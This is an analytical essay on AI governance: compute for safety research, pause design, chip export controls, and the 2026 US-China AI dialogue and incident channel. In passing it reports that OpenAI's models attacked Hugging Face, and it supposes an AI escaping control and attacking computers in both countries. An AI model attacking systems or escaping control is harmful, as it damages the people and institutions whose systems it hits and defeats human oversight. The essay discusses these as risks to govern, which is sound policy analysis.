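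Safety research has so far received a small share of compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their compute. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute went to safety, though the share was 12% for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic counted work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally, so the true share may be higher. If the share stays at 6% while compute grows fourfold a year, safety researchers' compute will also grow fourfold, but so will the compute used to train the models they have to study.

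Comparable figures for other developers would show whether Anthropic is typical. The research firm Glass.ai searched public profiles and found that about 3% of staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full-time on safety (373 of more than 11,000). Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimate was too low, but none gave its own number.

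*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking extra compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from capability research also delays each new level of AI, which gives safety research more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. In the paper's main case, taking compute from customers, mostly early on, cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with. Rules that also cut capability research lower the risk by at most one more percentage point under the same limit on customers' losses.

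That result depends on a regulator who limits how much customers may lose and how long any ability may be delayed. A regulator who accepted longer delays could probably reduce the risk further. Taking compute from customers would reduce the revenue that pays for the data centres, so heavily indebted companies would resist it.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

A common argument against a pause is that chips would keep accumulating, and developers would use them all at once when it ended. The long contracts make this more plausible, because suppliers would go on delivering equipment that the companies had to pay for. The effect depends on what the pause covers. In the example with tenfold growth, let roughly threefold growth in compute and a little over threefold growth in algorithms make up the total. A one-year pause would then have these effects:

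| What stops for a year | Jump in effective compute afterwards | Delay to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 10 times | None |
| Training runs and research on algorithms | 3 times | About 6 months |
| Both of these and the growth in chips | None | 1 year |

The first row is too pessimistic, since researchers learn from each large model and use it to speed up their work. But it shows why postponing one training run achieves so little, as Lifland found. Jumping straight to a far more capable model is also dangerous in itself, because developers would skip the intermediate models, whose smaller failures might have warned them.

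The argument is a good reason to design a pause carefully, but it doesn't show that a pause is useless. Even in the second row, AGI arrives six months later. After a pause, governments could also make developers scale up their training runs in steps, with tests at each one. For the pause itself, IFP suggests moving compute from the riskiest research to customers, new applications and safety work. Companies could quickly move it back, so inspectors would have to keep monitoring its use.

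A pause that only some developers observe has a worse problem, because a rival that kept training would gain algorithms and experience as well as chips. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (quoted in Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). The side that had paused would have a strong reason to use its whole stock of chips at once to catch up.

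### Whether one project would spend less

A merged American project could spend less by ending duplicated research. Three companies that each spent $6 billion on research and $2.4 billion on serving customers, roughly Anthropic's figures for half a year, would together spend about $25 billion. A merged project that ran one $6 billion research programme and served all three companies' customers would spend about $13 billion.

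Its leaders might prefer to keep the full research budget and train models three times larger. That would save nothing, and it would bring AGI forward by about six months if effective compute were growing tenfold a year, or about eight months if fivefold. A project set up to beat China would probably choose the larger models, as MacAskill's consortium would, but a sole developer with no foreign rival would have less reason to do so.

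An agreed limit on training, such as the one in the draft treaty or Plan A, would reduce research spending more, because developers could no longer use extra chips to train a more capable model. But companies would still build data centres to serve their customers, and these would add to the chips available for a rush if the agreement collapsed.

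## What the American and Chinese governments have done

The case for a single national project, like much of the case against slowing down, assumes that both governments are trying to reach AGI first. Their speeches, especially American ones, often suggest this, but their budgets, rules and official plans support it less well. Since 2024 the two governments have also held talks about the dangers of AI while competing over it.

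### An American race without an American project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI. It wanted the government to sign long-term contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and to give their supplies top priority. The commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which most researchers would call superintelligence. It didn't propose merging the companies, so its plan would have funded a faster race while American developers kept competing with each other. Congress has not set up the programme.

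President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and also compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its aim is to use AI in science, not to build AGI. The Department of Energy is connecting the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research in fields such as fusion and biotechnology. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google joined as partners but kept competing with one another. Genesis could still grow into a national AGI project, because it gives officials experience of working with the leading companies on the government's own computers.

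The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*. Most of its measures cut regulation, speed up permits for data centres or promote exports of American AI. A government could want all of these for economic reasons, though they would probably also bring AGI sooner.

Trump has publicly refused to slow the race down. In September 2026, he asked American companies not to slow their work, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. That month he also told the United Nations that America rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the standard reason: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that by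 November Trump was open to "reasonable" rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

In practice, the government has already made American companies wait. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which quotes Bessent's remark, describes a secret system that works like licensing but is officially called a "voluntary framework". The government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, opposes much of what the administration does, but it credits the administration with more caution than Trump claims for himself.

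These delays give outsiders more time to prepare for a model that could help hackers. They do much less to prevent loss of control, which can begin inside the company. The system also exempts Chinese open-weight models, so it delays only American releases.

### Slowing China with chip controls

The American government has put more effort into slowing China's AI development than into slowing domestic developers. It restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, revised the rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

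Trump has tightened some controls and loosened others. In late 2025 he suspended for one year a rule that extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on an American blacklist. In return, China suspended its own controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). In January 2026, the government began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

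A government that expected the first AGI to bring permanent dominance would have good reason not to sell its rival better chips. The rare-earth deal is harder to interpret, since American industry needs those metals too. But together these decisions look more like moves in a trade dispute than in an all-out race to AGI.

The newest rule closes a gap that let Chinese companies rent the best American chips in other countries, even though they couldn't buy them. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia.

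The rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies. Sellers now also need a licence for most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

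The limit is low for a frontier developer but high compared with the threshold in the MIRI draft treaty, under which governments would inspect anything above 16 H100s. At the treaty's conversion rate, 750 chips could repeat DeepSeek-R1's training in about two months. A Chinese company could also rent up to the limit at several unconnected sites, though splitting one large training run between them is hard.

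Commerce announced the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a sign that the departments disagreed about issuing it. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the AI talks with China, so he discusses shared dangers with Beijing while his department restricts China's access to advanced AI chips.

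If the controls work, they lengthen the American lead without requiring anyone to use it for safety testing, and they give Beijing a grievance to raise in any safety talks. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators think more controls will only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient.

### China's plans, money and warnings

China's 2017 national AI plan set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets of 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets measure how widely people use AI, not how capable it is. In April 2025, Xi likewise told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications.

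The best official evidence of Chinese interest in AGI is a Politburo statement from April 2023, which told officials to attach importance to developing it and to preventing its risks. But the Chinese term it used can also mean "general-purpose AI". ChatGPT had come out five months earlier, and the Politburo may simply have meant chatbots like it.

The Chinese state also spends less than a race to AGI would seem to require. Its latest chip fund, from 2024, has 344 billion yuan, and a national AI fund from 2025 has 60 billion. Together they provide about $56 billion over several years, little more than a quarter of what Alphabet alone plans to spend in 2026. That total excludes cheap electricity, bank loans and money from local governments, so the real figure is higher, but nobody outside China knows by how much.

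Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200 chips because China was trying to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This suggests that the Chinese government expects a long competition and will accept a slower start in return for its own chip industry. If it expected AGI within two or three years, it would want every good chip it could get. However, Bessent has an interest in making the sales look harmless. Chinese companies have also been renting American chips abroad, so they may be in more of a hurry than their government.

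China regulates AI more openly than the United States does. Since 2023, it has required companies to register public chatbots and have their security assessed, although the checks mostly concern political content. An official Chinese framework from September 2025 lists loss of human control among the risks of AI. Neither measure limits how capable a model may be.

Xi has called for AI to stay "under human control" at least three times since July 2026, when he launched an international AI organisation with 29 member countries. The Center for American Progress suggests he has a selfish reason to mean it, since a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's rule. The party probably thinks such an AI is more likely to come from a rushed American company than from a Chinese one.

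However, Xi has asked for human control, but not for a slower pace. ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead* reports that both leaders have resisted calls from American technology companies to slow down. Xi's language also helps China present itself to developing countries as the responsible power while it asks Washington to relax its chip controls.

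### Is the race an American story?

*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that there is little evidence of a Chinese state drive to reach AGI first, and that American companies and policymakers have done much to spread the idea of a race. He calls the idea dangerous because people who believe it will oppose regulation and cooperation, which could make it come true. The 2024 commission, for example, called for a race without much evidence that China was running one.

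The main evidence that China is seeking AGI comes from its companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive described a path to superintelligence. The government has noticed these companies, since Xi Jinping invited Liang and other executives to a meeting in February 2025. A government that wanted AGI could let companies pursue it without publishing a plan, as the American government does.

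A White House memo also accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Even if the accusation is right, it doesn't show that China wants to be first, because copying is a way to stay close behind at low cost.

I think Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about the Chinese state and only partly right about the race. Companies in both countries are trying to build AGI, and both governments help them, but neither government runs its own project to build it first. If that is correct, there is no Chinese government project for an American merger to counter.

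American developers could pause only slightly longer if China were following closely than if it were racing, because Chinese companies would catch up whether or not Beijing had ordered them to. China's motive matters more to the prospects for an agreement. A government that wants AI mainly for factories and offices would give up less by limiting the most advanced models than one that wants to dominate the world.

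False beliefs alone can also create pressure to race, as they did in the Manhattan Project and during the missile gap. Bessent's claim that "the Chinese won't pause" may be true, but neither government has publicly tested it by making an offer.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The agreement required little change from either government, because neither was known to be planning to let AI make that decision.

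Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and promised a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, judged that the summit had helped bring AI into a more practical framework for talks. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels between the governments would achieve.

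Before the next meeting, China's state broadcaster published a post proposing two principles for AI talks. It said negotiators should separate security threats from technological competition, and any American rules should also bind American companies. The first principle is harder to satisfy because Washington calls its chip controls a security measure, while Beijing calls them an attempt to hold China back. Unless the two governments agree on what counts as a security threat, either can reject a request it dislikes by claiming it is really about competition.

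Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng held the first session of a new AI dialogue in late September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Trump then wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and called for AI to remain under human control.

The Center for American Progress had published five requests for the September meetings. The published results met one of them fully and another in part:

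| Request | Result in September |
|---|---|
| An emergency line for AI safety | Agreed, without public rules for its use |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" | None published |
| A working group on pacing, with a date | A general dialogue, to meet again by November |
| A promise to publish research on alignment and control | None |
| A joint statement by the presidents on loss of control | None |

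The two governments described the dialogue and the incident channel in nearly the same way, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) show. One difference is that Xinhua, China's state news agency, kept writing "artificial intelligence" instead of Trump's preferred term. CBS News reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

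If an AI escaped and attacked computers in both countries, a quick call over the channel might stop either government from blaming the other and retaliating. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant a call or what each side would report. Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, pointed out that most governments have no AI department to call. He also said that sales of advanced chips weren't part of the talks.

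### Shenzhen and the unwritten understanding

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next talks to cover how to test advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the most useful safety proposal on the public agenda, since both countries could improve their tests without either giving up any lead it had. The rule on rented chips came six days later, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to it.

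Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's account, they promised more cooperation on AI, and Global Times (2026) reports that Xi again called for human control. Bessent announced the main result on American television the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA reports that this understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

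The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the nuclear promise of 2024 but is much vaguer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. The two governments would have to decide which actions are "major" and whether a tired officer's two-second approval of a machine's advice counts as human involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on such advice.

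Even a precise version of the understanding would mainly reduce the risk of war, because it covers how armies use AI, not how developers train it. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that America "must stay ahead".

None of these meetings produced limits on the size of training runs, the capability of models or the speed of development, and none set up any of the inspections that the treaty designs depend on. It is unclear whether the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen counted as the session of the AI dialogue that was due by the end of November.

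### Before the Miami summit

Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The publicly known preparations are mostly about trade. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule, and that the trade truce must be extended by 10 January. Democrats in the new Congress are likely to demand stricter chip controls. China could easily demand concessions on chips in return for progress on AI safety, as it did for rare earths in 2025.

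A new accusation has made the talks harder. On 4 December, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to break into several American agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. China denied it. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* doesn't mention any use of the incident channel.

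An accident that began in one country and threatened the other would test the channel better than espionage does, because no government would report its own spies to its rival. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face two months before the governments agreed on the channel, so that incident could not test it, and there has been no such public test since. Until there is one, or the governments announce a drill, nobody outside them can tell whether anyone would answer.

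### How much the talks reveal

The talks show that two rivals can discuss a shared danger in the same week that they fight over chips. The talks have not yet changed the pace of development. American companies kept releasing frontier models after the September summit, and Anthropic didn't cite diplomacy as a reason for delaying its next training run.

Xi's and Trump's statements are weak evidence of what they would do. A statement is good evidence of intent only if someone who didn't mean it would lose something by making it. Xi loses nothing by calling for human control while China is behind, and he would gain if the United States slowed down. Trump has reason to sound unwilling, both to reassure investors and to get more in return for any concession. His claim that China also wants to leave AI alone was convenient for him too.

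Both governments would reveal more by taking actions that require some sacrifice. Either could tell the other about an embarrassing accident at one of its own companies, let foreign inspectors into a single data centre, or delay a domestic training run and offer proof. The American delays to Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 come closest so far, because American companies lost sales. But Washington imposed the delays for its own security and asked China for nothing in return, so they don't show how it would behave in an agreement.

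The Cold War gives some reason to hope that small steps can lead to larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests less than two months later. But both agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis, whereas the United States and China set up their hotline before any comparable scare. So far, only one of the American and Chinese presidents talks as if he expects to need it.
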